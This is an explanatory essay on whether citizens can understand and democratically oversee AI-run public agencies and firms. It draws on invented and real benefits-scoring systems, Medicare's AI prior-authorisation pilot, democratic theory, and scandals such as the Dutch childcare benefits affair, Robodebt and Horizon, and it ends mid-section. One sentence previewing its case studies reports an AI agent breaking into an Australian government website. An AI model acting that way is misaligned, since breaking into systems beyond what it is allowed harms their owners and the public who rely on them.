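# Can Citizens Still Understand an Economy and State Run by AI?

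## What does it mean for citizens to understand an AI-run economy and state?

Public agencies and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help choose which benefit claims to check and which medical treatments to pay for. In a democracy, the people affected by such decisions should have some control over them. Democratic oversight is the ability of citizens, directly or through representatives, courts and the press, to find out what those in power are doing, judge it and change it. Oversight requires understanding, and some researchers worry that citizens will lose that understanding as AI takes over more of the work of firms, markets and the state. "Understanding AI" can mean several things, and an invented case helps to distinguish them.

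Suppose a benefits agency pays housing support to 100,000 households. It used to check randomly chosen claims. Two years ago the minister in charge bought an AI system from a private company. The system compares each claim with past cases of fraud and error, gives it a score, and sends the 5,000 highest-scoring claims each year to human investigators. Payment stops until an investigator has checked the claim, which takes about six weeks. Investigators find something wrong with 1,000 of the 5,000 claims. The other 4,000 households did nothing wrong and went about six weeks without the money.

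### Four kinds of understanding

One of those 4,000 is a woman who has just moved flat. Her letter from the agency says only that her claim is under review. She may think that a neighbour reported her or that she filled in a form badly, so she waits. She lacks *awareness*, which means knowing that an AI system made or shaped a decision. If she had it, she could at least complain about the system's decision and ask for a person to look at why it picked her out.

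Her complaint may still go nowhere, because the caseworker who answers the phone did not choose the system and cannot switch it off. *Knowledge of responsibility* is knowing who chose the system, who runs it and who can change it. If she and her neighbours know that the minister bought it and could cancel the contract, they can vote the minister out, even if they do not know how the scoring works.

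To judge whether to keep an AI system, citizens need *knowledge of outcomes*: what the system does to people, how often it errs and how it compares with the alternatives. Four in five of the households that the benefits system flags have done nothing wrong. But suppose that 2% of all claims have something wrong with them. The random checks that the system replaced would then find about 100 bad claims in every 5,000 and stop the payments of 4,900 innocent households, so the AI system finds ten times as many errors in the same number of checks. Citizens who know only how often the system's flags are wrong will want to scrap it, while those who know only the comparison will want to leave it alone. Someone who knows both, and knows that payments stop for six weeks during an investigation, might demand a policy change that has little to do with AI, such as paying people until the investigator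 has finished.

None of this would explain why the woman who moved got a high score. Suppose two government databases recorded her move on different dates, so for a few weeks she seemed to be claiming for two homes, and the system had learned to treat that as a sign of fraud. Error rates might hint at the problem if someone thought to count how many flagged people had recently moved. But finding the fault itself requires *knowledge of mechanism*, which means knowing how the system gets from its inputs to its decision. In this case, someone has to trace what the system does with an address.

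This fourfold division is the reference's own, and the boundaries between its parts are imprecise. For example, people often look for a mechanism because they have noticed an odd outcome. Still, a person can have any one of the four without the others. The engineer who built the scoring may know exactly how it treats an address but not know that anyone missed the rent.

A system is *opaque* when the people it affects cannot see or cannot follow how it works. Some systems are opaque because their owners keep them secret. Others are open to inspection, but inspectors still cannot follow them. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) explains that an administrator can trace an ordinary database query step by step, while an AI system's reasons for flagging someone may be hard to explain or even to reproduce. *AI and Democracy* (Shevin, Born and Kirby,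 2026) draws on 40 interviews with researchers, funders and advocates, in which one concern was that opaque systems in public benefits leave people without a way to seek redress.

### A real agency, and who knows what about it

Britain has a system similar to the invented one. People who claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment, and a machine learning model scores these requests for risk of fraud. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an entry in the government's public list of algorithmic tools, describes the procedure. The model refers high-risk requests to an employee, who approves or declines them. The department mixes in requests from a control group and doesn't show the employee the risk score or reveal that the model made the referral. The purpose, which seems sensible, is to keep the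 score from swaying the employee. But a claimant who calls to ask whether a computer flagged her request may reach an official who doesn't know.

A claimant who finds the entry can easily learn who is responsible, because it names the responsible office and states that no outside company is involved. But the claimant can learn almost nothing about how the model works. The department withholds the model's architecture and training data, along with the number of requests it handles, under freedom-of-information law.

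Outcomes lie somewhere in between. The model accounts for a small part of the improvement, though a reader of the entry could easily think the effect was large. According to the entry, the model is about three times as good at finding risky requests as a random sample, and it "contributed to more than halving" the estimated scale of the fraud. Its small share became clear only when the department's top civil servant wrote to members of parliament, as Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports. Over three years the model had led staff to reject around 7,000 requests and had directly saved less than £5 million. By comparison, the department granted 1.4 million advances in a single recent year, and the annual loss that worried auditors at the start was up to £100 million.

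Hardly any claimant will have read that letter, and perhaps that is fine. A society can understand more than any one citizen does, because different people can know different parts. Claimants get some protection from the bodies that examine the department's work, even if they have never heard of them. Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, reported in *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) that the department had one such model in use and four more in development or testing. Campaigning lawyers at Foxglove forced the department to explain a benefits fraud algorithm. Their *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* concludes that, to the best of their knowledge, it was not unfairly targeting disabled people, but that the department should have published the facts before it started. The IMA, which protects the rights of European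 citizens in Britain, looked into whether the processing of advances discriminated by nationality and closed the matter with no further action (*DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026).

Knowledge divided among many people is useful only if they can combine it. In the invented agency, a welfare adviser may notice that half her clients with stopped payments have just moved, while an engineer at the company knows how the system reads addresses. Together they know enough to identify the fault, but if the adviser never reaches anyone who can question the engineer, payments will keep stopping. Courts, newspapers and parliamentary committees exist partly to connect such people. Another way to do this is through a *mini-public*, a group of citizens, chosen at random or to mirror the population, who learn about an issue, discuss it and report their conclusions.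 Forty residents drawn by lot might spend three weekends hearing from the adviser, the engineer and the minister.

Giovanola (2026), in *AI and Democratic Citizenship*, argues that if people let AI form their political judgments, society as a whole may lose some of the competence that democracy relies on. She links this to gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, state and culture as AI replaces human participation.

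### How much AI runs today

The United States government publishes an inventory of its AI uses. Brookings counted more than 3,600 uses across 41 agencies for 2025, five times the number for 2023. Estimates of growth from 2024 to 2025 differ. Brookings puts it at 69%, while Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts it at 105% because it starts from a lower 2024 total. Agencies labelled 445 of the uses "high-impact", which roughly means that the AI's output is the main basis for an outcome. Among projects with a reported stage, nearly 60% were pilots or had not yet launched.

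An inventory like this counts systems, whether they affect a dozen people or a million. It also gives little detail on what a citizen would want to know. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lack some of the required information about how the agency manages the risks, a category that includes testing and appeals.

More is at stake in Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, than in a cash advance. Since January 2026, patients in six states have needed prior approval for more than a dozen procedures under a pilot programme called WISeR. Private companies review the requests using AI, and they earn a share of the money Medicare saves when a request does not end in a paid claim. A human clinician must review every denial. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits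 the government for Congress, nonetheless found that the programme "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. A Senate attempt to repeal the pilot failed in July by 46 votes to 50, and it was still running in November.

Outsiders have learned a good deal about WISeR, but mostly about its outcomes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the records and obtained about 1,000 pages. According to *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), the records show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in three months and that one request went unanswered for 83 days. In the same records, doctors complained that patients were left in pain. The foundation is a campaigning organisation, and Hanson points out that a later batch of letters between Medicare and the companies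 does not establish that anyone lost necessary care. How the system reaches its decisions is still not public. Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics* reports that before the launch, Medicare and one contractor declined to disclose the logic of that contractor's algorithm.

The records also show that the phrase "AI-run" can mislead. A month before the programme started, the contractor for Ohio told Medicare that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. Patients in Ohio could therefore expect automatic approval at first from a programme known for its AI. The auditors objected to the transfer of authority to companies, which would have happened even if the companies had used clerks.

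The most ambitious plan comes from the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy. In April 2026 its government set out to move half of its sectors, services and operations within two years to "agentic" AI, systems that carry out a series of actions on their own. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* describes the aim as autonomous execution and decision-making. A month later the government had launched four agents, for procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat* (2026) gives them much more limited roles than the plan describes. The procurement agent "supports procurement teams", and the customer service agent finds information for human staff.

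Firms present a similar mixture of wide use and modest delegation. In a US Census Bureau survey taken around the turn of the year, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI in some business function, or 32% if each firm counts in proportion to its workforce. Two thirds of the users relied on it solely to assist with tasks that people do, and only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of it. Firms expected the 18% to become 22% within six months, and they were about right. The bureau's regular survey, as tabulated in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, had the share at 21.8% in late July and 25.0% by 1 November. Among firms with at least 250 employees it was about 41% in early October, by the calculation of Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. (The title refers to a presidential order, because of which the survey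 now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence". The November figure comes from the new wording, so the series has a small break in it.)

Executives report higher use of AI but very little effect from it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms use AI. Nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the past three years.

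These averages don't show where AI already affects what customers get. Private insurers that run Medicare plans use it in deciding whether to approve treatment, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. In Britain, three quarters of the financial firms that regulators surveyed in 2024 were using AI. The survey is old for this subject, and the regulators are updating it, but it is unusually specific about how much firms delegate to AI. Some automated decision-making was involved in 55% of the uses, and 2% were fully autonomous, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that nearly half of the firms using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it. So if a bank's system turns a customer down, the bank's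 staff may not fully understand why either.

Today, "AI-run" describes some narrow processes, such as scoring requests for a cash advance, sorting medical approvals, and making a small share of decisions in finance. Applied to a whole economy or state, the term is a projection. People still sign most of the decisions that matter, but it is less clear how reassuring that is. Giovanola fears that democratic institutions will keep formal authority while losing real control over what happens in their name, and counting AI systems would not detect that loss.

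### The question in testable form

*AI and Democracy* (George and Klaus, 2026) describes a 2025 survey in which 37% of Californians answered "don't know" when asked whether AI had improved their access to government services. Those answers may reflect a gap in understanding, in awareness, or in knowledge of outcomes, and one survey cannot show whether the gap is growing. It is also not clear that the gap does any harm if auditors and journalists know what these respondents do not.

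To test this worry against evidence, we need to ask which of the four kinds of understanding oversight requires, who must have it, and whether it is being lost. Documented scandals in automated government can help answer the first two questions, because we can examine what the people who exposed them knew. If they succeeded without knowing how the systems worked, then a public that cannot follow the workings of AI is less of a threat to democracy than it sounds. If a handful of such people were enough, teaching everyone may be the wrong remedy. Showing that understanding has been lost requires measuring the same kind of understanding, in the same sort of people, on at least two dates.

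## Does democratic control require citizens to understand what they control?

How much we should worry about citizens who cannot follow AI depends on how much they need to understand to control it. Political theorists argued about this long before computers, using railways, tariffs and power plants as examples. Two American books of the 1920s still represent the main positions.

### Lippmann and Dewey

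The journalist Walter Lippmann (1925), in *The phantom public*, compared the ordinary citizen to a "deaf spectator in the back row" who knows that the play affects him but cannot follow it. Although Lippmann spent most of his time watching public affairs, he admitted that he could not keep up either. He read a new 500-page school textbook on citizenship that covered city, labour, banking and many other problems, but found no hint of how someone with a job and children was supposed to follow them all. He did not expect more education to help, because public problems change faster than schools can teach them.

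Lippmann therefore gave the public a much smaller job. Insiders, such as the managers of a railway and the officials who regulate it, deal with the substance of a question. Everyone else is an outsider, who can only support or oppose the insiders. Outsiders arrive when there is a crisis, know little about what led to it, and leave when it is over. They can judge whether those in charge are following a settled rule or doing as they please. Where they have no such test to apply, Lippmann advised them to stay out.

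In the example of the invented benefits agency, an AI system leads officials to stop the payments of 4,000 innocent households a year. A citizen who followed Lippmann's advice would ask whether the agency has published rules for stopping payments and whether it follows them. She would need awareness and some knowledge of responsibility, but no knowledge of mechanism, such as how the system treats an address. But she may never have occasion to ask, because 4,000 households waiting at home for six weeks may never look like a crisis to anyone. Lippmann accepted that the public does not challenge power that avoids provoking a crisis, and that somebody else has to object first.

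In *The public and its problems*, the philosopher John Dewey (1927) agreed that ordinary voters could not work through a tariff schedule or decide what to do with a nitrate plant. But he defined a public differently, as the people who feel the serious effects of dealings they took no part in, and who therefore share an interest in controlling those effects. For example, two merchants' conversation is private unless they use it to plan a monopoly, which would affect other people.

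On this view, citizens know their own needs better than experts do. Dewey wrote that the wearer of a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker is the best judge of how to fix it. Experts who never hear from citizens become a class with interests of their own and lose touch with the needs they are meant to serve. Citizens must be able to judge what experts' findings mean for their common concerns, but they do not have to carry out the investigations themselves.

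To form a public, people who suffer a harm must also recognise its source. Dewey wrote that many consequences are "felt rather than perceived", because the people who suffer them do not trace them to their source. His example was the American farmers who borrowed and expanded when the First World War raised food prices, then were left with mortgages and a smaller market when the war ended. Similarly, the woman whose housing payment stopped after she moved flat knows exactly how she has been harmed, but she thinks a neighbour reported her. Until the 4,000 people affected learn that the same system flagged them all, each has what seems to be a private problem.

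Lippmann and Dewey disagree more about what insiders can know without citizens than about how much citizens know. Lippmann thought the parties directly involved in a dispute understand it best, while Dewey thought officials could not understand a problem until the people affected told them about it. Dewey seems closer to the truth about automated decisions. When investigators clear a household after six weeks, the agency may record only a completed check, and nobody there will learn about the missed rent unless the tenant complains.

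### Is it worth a voter's time?

Even citizens who could learn enough might sensibly decide not to. The economist Anthony Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, argued that most voters have no selfish reason to study politics, and some invented numbers show why. Suppose that a voter would be $10,000 better off if the right party won, and that her vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the election. Voting for the right party instead of the wrong one is then worth

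$10,000 × 1/10,000,000 = $0.001,

or a tenth of a cent. Even this is a ceiling, because it assumes that without studying she would certainly have voted wrongly. If study raises her chance of choosing well from 50% to 75%, it is worth a quarter as much. An evening spent on audit reports costs her far more than that.

Everyone would gain from a well-informed electorate, since the government would have to serve it. But each person gets that benefit whether or not she informs herself, so each has a reason to leave the effort to others, a result Downs called rational ignorance.

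The calculation changes if the voter cares about other people, as Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan argued in *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007). If the better party is worth $100 to each of 100 million people, the total stake is $10 billion, and a one-in-ten-million chance of securing it is worth $1,000. An evening's reading then seems well worth the time. This is a good answer to Downs on motive, but a voter who cares about everyone still has limited time and must choose between reading about benefits, hospitals, schools and defence.

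Downs allowed that it can make sense to be well informed if you enjoy it, expect a very close election, want to influence other people's votes, or lobby. Journalists, campaigners and companies that sell AI to the state have such reasons. Everyone else picks up what Downs called "free" information, from small talk or from the radio on the way to work. A missing housing payment is free information too. But much of the rest comes from persuaders who, as Downs noted, supply only the facts that help their side, so money can buy influence even if nobody lies.

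### What a crowd can get right

It may not matter if each voter knows only a little. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved what is now called the jury theorem. It applies when a group votes between two options, one of which is right, and each voter has the same chance of choosing it, independently of the others. If that chance is above 50%, the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

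If 101 voters are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. That figure is the sum of the chances of exactly 51 correct votes, exactly 52, and so on up to 101. On average, between 55 and 56 voters are right, and the number typically varies by about five either way, so it seldom falls below 51. With 1,001 such voters, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time. The theorem also works in reverse. If each of the 101 voters is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time, and adding voters lowers that chance further.

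This result depends on the voters making different mistakes, so that their errors cancel. Suppose instead that all 101 take their answer from one source, such as a newspaper, a party leader or an AI assistant, which is right 70% of the time. The majority is then also right 70% of the time, however many people vote. The group's accuracy falls from 84% to 70%, even though each voter's accuracy rises from 55% to 70%.

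A shared source can make the majority less reliable even if only some voters follow it. If 30 voters follow the source and the other 71 still judge for themselves at 55%, the majority is again right only about 70% of the time. When the source is wrong, 51 of the 71 independent voters would have to be right to outvote the bloc, which almost never happens. A public's competence therefore depends on both how much its members know and how varied their sources are, and a survey that tests people one at a time will miss the variety of sources.

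The theorem also applies only to questions that have a right answer, such as whether the scoring system finds more bad claims than random checks do. The question of how many innocent households the system should be allowed to harm in the process has no right answer, or at least none that an expert could look up.

### Rule by the knowledgeable

If voters do worse than chance on some questions, one response is to give more power to people who do better. The philosopher Jason Brennan argues for taking this idea seriously in *Against Democracy* (2016). He reasons that a defendant could fairly object to jurors who had ignored the evidence, and that citizens have a similar complaint when ignorant voters decide how to govern them. The alternatives he discusses include an exam for the right to vote and extra votes for people who pass one. In another, everyone votes and takes a test of political knowledge,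 and statisticians then estimate what the same public would have chosen if it had been fully informed.

David Estlund had already raised two objections to such schemes in *Democratic Authority* (2008). The first is that knowing more than other people does not by itself give anyone the right to rule them. The second is that the people who pass the exam may share biases that do more harm than their knowledge does good, even if nobody can identify those biases in advance. Brennan's statistical version partly meets the second objection, because it can correct for the income, race and sex of those who score well.

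It cannot correct for a badly chosen exam. In the benefits case, questions about machine learning would favour the engineer, while questions about living on housing support would favour the claimant, so whoever sets the exam decides which of them counts as knowledgeable. Dewey worried, more practically, that if the masses really are as ignorant and unstable as the advocates of expert rule suppose, they are even less fit to submit quietly to government by intellectuals. Brennan's argument is strongest on questions of fact and much weaker on what a society should want.

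### Citizens choose the aims

That difference suggests a way to use expertise without taking away anyone's vote. Christiano (2012), in *Deliberative Systems*, proposes that citizens choose a society's basic aims, including how much of one aim to give up for another. Parties put together packages of aims, voters choose among them, legislators bargain over the result, and experts and officials work out the means. He argues that people come to understand values and their own interests by living their lives, whereas understanding policy is a full-time job. For example, economists would judge whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, while citizens would decide how many lost jobs a pay rise is worth.

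Christiano sees two ways this division of labour can go wrong. The people who do the detailed work may pursue aims of their own, and politicians, who are not experts either, may ignore what the experts know. He names four safeguards: solidarity, overlapping understanding, competition and sanctions. With overlapping understanding, for example, a legislator's aide with some training in economics can question an economist and explain the answer to the legislator. Citizens still help judge whether the whole system is pursuing the aims they chose. Christiano acknowledges that the evidence for the safeguards is incomplete, and he claims only that a division of labour *can* work this way.

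AI makes it harder to separate aims from means. In the invented agency, somebody decided to investigate the 5,000 highest-scoring claims. Suppose that the top 2,500 contain 700 bad claims and 1,800 good ones. Investigating the next 2,500 catches another 300 bad claims but stops payments to another 2,200 innocent households. Christiano reserves this sort of trade-off for citizens, but in practice an engineer may have made it by typing a number into a settings file. Citizens could take the decision back without learning how the system scores claims. They would need those few figures on outcomes, and they would need to know that somebody had made a choice.

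### Whom to believe

They would also need a reason to believe the figures. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that people who cannot assess a scientific claim can still assess the people who make it. They can check whether someone has published in the field, whether other experts rely on the work, and whether the person has conflicts of interest or a record of misleading statements. They can also watch how the person responds to criticism. In her example, a man who rejects evolution says that no fossils link one species to another. When a palaeontologist lists a series of them leading to the modern whale, the man repeats his claim, and even someone who knows no biology can see that he has not answered.

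The last test is whether the trustworthy experts agree. Anderson applied these tests to climate change, using only what a person with a high-school education could find near the top of a web search. Through Wikipedia, she found a review of published papers in which 75% accepted that humans were warming the planet, 25% took no position and none disagreed. The tests were easy to apply, yet many Americans rejected the theory of human-caused warming. She blames irresponsible media, social circles divided by party, and people's tendency to distrust experts whose findings clash with their values.

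Anderson's method works less well on a single automated system. Thousands of researchers work on climate change, so there is a literature to survey. Perhaps a dozen people know a given agency's fraud model, and if they all work for the agency or its supplier, they all have a conflict of interest. Anderson advises lay people to suspend judgment until experts agree, but the system keeps stopping payments in the meantime. Her test of how people respond to criticism still applies. If someone asks a minister how many innocent households lost their payments, and the minister replies with the amount of fraud the system has found, any listener can tell that the minister has not answered the question.

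People also rely on *cues*, signals from a trusted person or body that let someone reach a judgment without studying the matter, and these can work well. In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994), Arthur Lupia studied how Californians voted on five complicated, competing ballot measures on car insurance in 1988. He found that voters who knew little about the measures, but knew which ones the insurance industry wanted, voted much like people who had studied them. The industry's position was informative because voters knew that the industry did not share drivers' interests.

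Lupia and Mathew McCubbins set out the general conditions in *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998). The listener has to think that the speaker knows something useful and has a reason to be truthful. The reason may be that their interests coincide. If they don't, it may be that someone could check the statement, that lying carries a penalty, or that the speaker has visibly spent money or effort that would make no sense if the claim were false. These conditions only partly hold for the organisations that make and use AI.

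| Condition | AI developers | Public agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Often know the mechanism best, but may not see what happens to people afterwards | Can know the outcomes if they count them, but may not understand a system they bought |
| Shared interests | Partial: they want a system that works, and they want to sell it | Partial: they want to serve the public, and they want savings and no scandal |
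| Verification | Weak where outsiders have no access to the system | Stronger, since auditors, courts and legislatures can demand records |
| Penalties for lying | Customers, investors and regulators can take them to court | Officials can lose their posts for misleading a legislature |
| Costly effort | Publishing unflattering test results, delaying a sale | Paying for an outside evaluation, suspending a system |

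Penalties for lying don't prevent statements that are true but flattering. Britain's welfare department wrote that its model for screening benefit advances had "contributed to" a large fall in fraud, which was true, although the model's share was small. Verification deals with such statements better, provided that the checker asks for the comparison the speaker left out.

In *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss*, the legal scholar Ilya Somin argues that information shortcuts do not overcome voters' ignorance and sometimes make it worse. He has a point, because voters need some knowledge to use a shortcut. Punishing an official when payments stop is a sensible shortcut, but it fails if voters punish the mayor when the minister bought the payment system. Shortcuts can replace a great deal of knowledge about how a system works, but they are not much help to people who do not know who is responsible for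 it.

### Do governments owe people reasons?

The arguments so far treat understanding as a way to get better decisions. Some philosophers think that those who govern owe people an explanation even if the decisions are good. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), Seth Lazar starts from the idea that power over others is acceptable only if the right people hold it and use it by proper procedures. A political community cannot insist on these conditions unless its members can tell whether they are met, so the powerful must be able to explain their decisions, including the computer systems behind them, to any reasonably competent member. On this view, the benefits agency would owe an explanation to the public as well as to the woman who lost her payment, and the system's accuracy would not be enough to excuse its failure to give one.

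John Danaher reaches a gloomier conclusion in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He adapts Estlund's objection to rule by experts, arguing that an algorithmic system may make better decisions than people do and still subject them to reasoning they can neither follow nor take part in. He doubts that people could successfully resist such systems, or find ways to keep up with them, without giving up other things they value in public decisions.

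One objection to requiring understanding is that good results are enough. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and few patients felt wronged. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London similarly argues that well-tested accuracy can matter more than an explanation in medical AI. The objection is a strong one. If an opaque system wrongly stopped payments to 2,000 households and an understandable system wrongly stopped payments to 4,000, insisting on the understandable system would leave 2,000 more families short of rent.

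But a claimant cannot refuse to have her claim scored, as a patient can refuse aspirin. Good average results also don't help her if her own case went wrong. She needs a reason she can dispute, such as "Our records show you living at two addresses", which she could answer with a copy of her lease. The rest of the public needs to know who authorised the system and how well it works. On this reading, the duty to explain is largely a duty to tell people who is responsible and what the results are, and to explain as much of the mechanism as someone needs to challenge a particular decision.

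Not every decision needs its own public justification. In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson say leaders should justify their decisions and respond to citizens' arguments. But they also allow bargaining and even secret operations, as long as using these methods is itself justified. By the same logic, citizens might accept a system they cannot understand if they can understand the reasons for relying on it.

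### The central bank precedent

Democracies already oversee central banks whose work most citizens don't fully understand. In Britain the elected government sets an inflation target of 2% a year, and a nine-member committee at the Bank of England chooses the interest rate that it thinks will meet the target. Few citizens could check the committee's forecasts, but a separate body, the Office for National Statistics, measures inflation, and the committee publishes its members' votes. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to explain why in an open letter to the finance minister. Citizens can also get a rough sense of inflation from the prices they see in shops.

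In October 2022 UK inflation reached 11.1%. Anyone could see that the Bank of England had missed its inflation target, but it was much harder to say how far the bank was to blame, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices. The bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, to examine its forecasting, and in 2024 he reported serious shortcomings, including out-of-date software. The public didn't need to understand the bank's forecasting to see that something was wrong, but it took a specialist to look for faults in it.

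In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, considers when it is acceptable to delegate power to an unelected agency. His conditions include a clear goal that outsiders can monitor and the public broadly agrees on. The agency also must not have to make big choices about who gains and who loses. Central banks have trouble meeting this last condition. Their bond purchases after the 2008 financial crisis raised the value of assets owned mostly by richer households.

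A benefits agency with a fraud model is much further from meeting the conditions than a central bank is. It has no agreed figure for how many innocent households it may investigate for each bad claim it finds, and its choice of whom to investigate decides who bears the burden. A legislature could narrow the gap by setting a limit on wrongly stopped payments and having auditors measure them. Without a public target and independent measurement, the example of central banks is a weak reason to trust an agency's system that people cannot follow.

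### Voting on data centers

American voters recently made many decisions about AI without having to understand it. They voted on data centers, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*, reports that on 3 November voters approved 27 local measures that restricted or opposed data centers, including five full bans and twelve partial ones, and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. On the remaining measure, voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a proposal to review certain developments. Just over half of the 41 measures were in Ohio, and nine were non-binding.

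The voters' concerns were local. In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) names electricity costs, land use and local control. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) describes anger over utility costs and pollution, and a years-long fight by Black environmental organisers.

Dewey would have called these people a public, because they felt or expected effects from deals they had no part in, traced those effects to a particular kind of building, and used their votes to control it. The years of organising suggest that tracing the effects took work. In Grove City, Ohio, voters gave themselves a say over any development that uses more than 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. People can set and enforce such limits without knowing how a language model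 works.

A follower of Lippmann could see the same results as outsiders meddling in the substance of a question. On this reading, voters noticed the local drawbacks and overlooked the benefits, which supporters say include economic growth and tax revenue for stagnant regions, according to Fortune (2025). Voters may also have misjudged what a ban would achieve. Electricity prices depend partly on demand across a regional grid, so a town that turns a data center away may still pay more for power if a company builds it in the next county.

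The results alone are not enough to choose between these readings, because they do not show whether voters were right about their bills. They also come from places where someone cared enough to put the issue on the ballot. Still, the mood extended beyond those places. In a September 2025 poll that Fortune cites, only 44% of Americans said they would welcome a data center nearby.

On either reading, voters gained some control over where companies put the computers, but not over what the computers are used for. A town in Ohio can ban data centers without changing any decision about benefits or medical care. People who live near a data center can see it and meet at the town hall to discuss it, but those wrongly flagged by a scoring system live all over the country and may never learn of one another. Somebody has to find the pattern of errors before they can act on it.

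## Who has uncovered the failures of automated systems, and what did they need to know?

Records of five failures of automated systems show who noticed first, what they knew and what finally forced a change. Two happened at benefits agencies, one in the Netherlands and one in Australia. The other three involved accounting software at the British Post Office, rent-setting software in the United States, and an AI agent that broke into an Australian government website.

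### Two benefits scandals

Dutch parents can claim an allowance towards the cost of childcare. From the mid-2000s until 2019, the tax office that pays it demanded the whole allowance back over small mistakes. For example, a parent who had received €12,000 but could not show that she had paid the last €200 of her own share might have to repay all €12,000. The office labelled many parents fraudsters and refused them ordinary repayment plans. The government has since recognised around 40,000 parents as victims.

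AI played a smaller part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal than its reputation suggests. From 2013 the tax office used a machine learning model to score applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model gave people without Dutch nationality higher risk scores, and that officials could not see why it had flagged an application. Amnesty is a campaigning organisation, but the Dutch data protection authority had already found in 2020 that the tax office's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Still, the law and officials' strict reading of it turned small mistakes into ruinous debts, and in the case that exposed the scandal, human fraud investigators had chosen the targets.

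That case began in 2014, when the tax office stopped payments to about 300 families who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven. The owner's wife, Eva González Pérez, was a lawyer, and she took on the parents' appeals. Each parent could see only her own file, but González Pérez saw that the office was making the same accusation against many families without evidence about any of them. The national ombudsman took the parents' side in 2017. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws, and the members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, then spent years getting documents out of the finance ministry. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), and the government resigned a month later.

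The people who uncovered the failures relied on knowing what the outcomes were and who was responsible for them. Details of the risk model became public only in 2020 and 2021, when the scandal was already national news.

Australia's Robodebt scheme used no AI. It divided the income a benefit recipient had declared for a tax year by 26 and treated the result as her income in every fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and correctly reported no income while she claimed benefits for the other half. Her yearly income was A$26,000, so the system counted A$1,000 as her income in every fortnight, including the 13 when she earned nothing. It then demanded benefits back from her unless she could prove otherwise, often with payslips that were years old.

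Peter Whiteford explained in The Conversation that Robodebt's method assumed stable earnings, which few casual workers or students have. A royal commission later asked him to examine the method. Its report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, concluded that the results were neither accurate nor lawful. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the debts wrongly claimed from about 433,000 people at more than A$1.7 billion.

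Recipients noticed the mistake almost at once, because they knew when they had worked. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it until November 2019. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way would be unlawful without a new act of parliament.

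Some recipients appealed to a tribunal and won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes numerous decisions that rejected income averaging while the scheme carried on. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the department did not appeal them to a higher body, so one person's win did not help others with the same problem. The ombudsman also investigated, but the royal commission found that officials had misled his office, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) records that the commissioner criticised the office too. The scheme ended only after Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, took cases to the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded the case of Deanna Amato, one of the legal service's clients.

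### Horizon

Horizon is the non-AI accounting software that Fujitsu supplies to British post offices. Bugs sometimes made it look as if money was missing from a branch, and the Post Office then demanded the money from the postmaster who ran the branch or prosecuted them for theft or false accounting. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) estimates that courts convicted about 1,000 people based on Horizon evidence. About 10,000 people are eligible for compensation.

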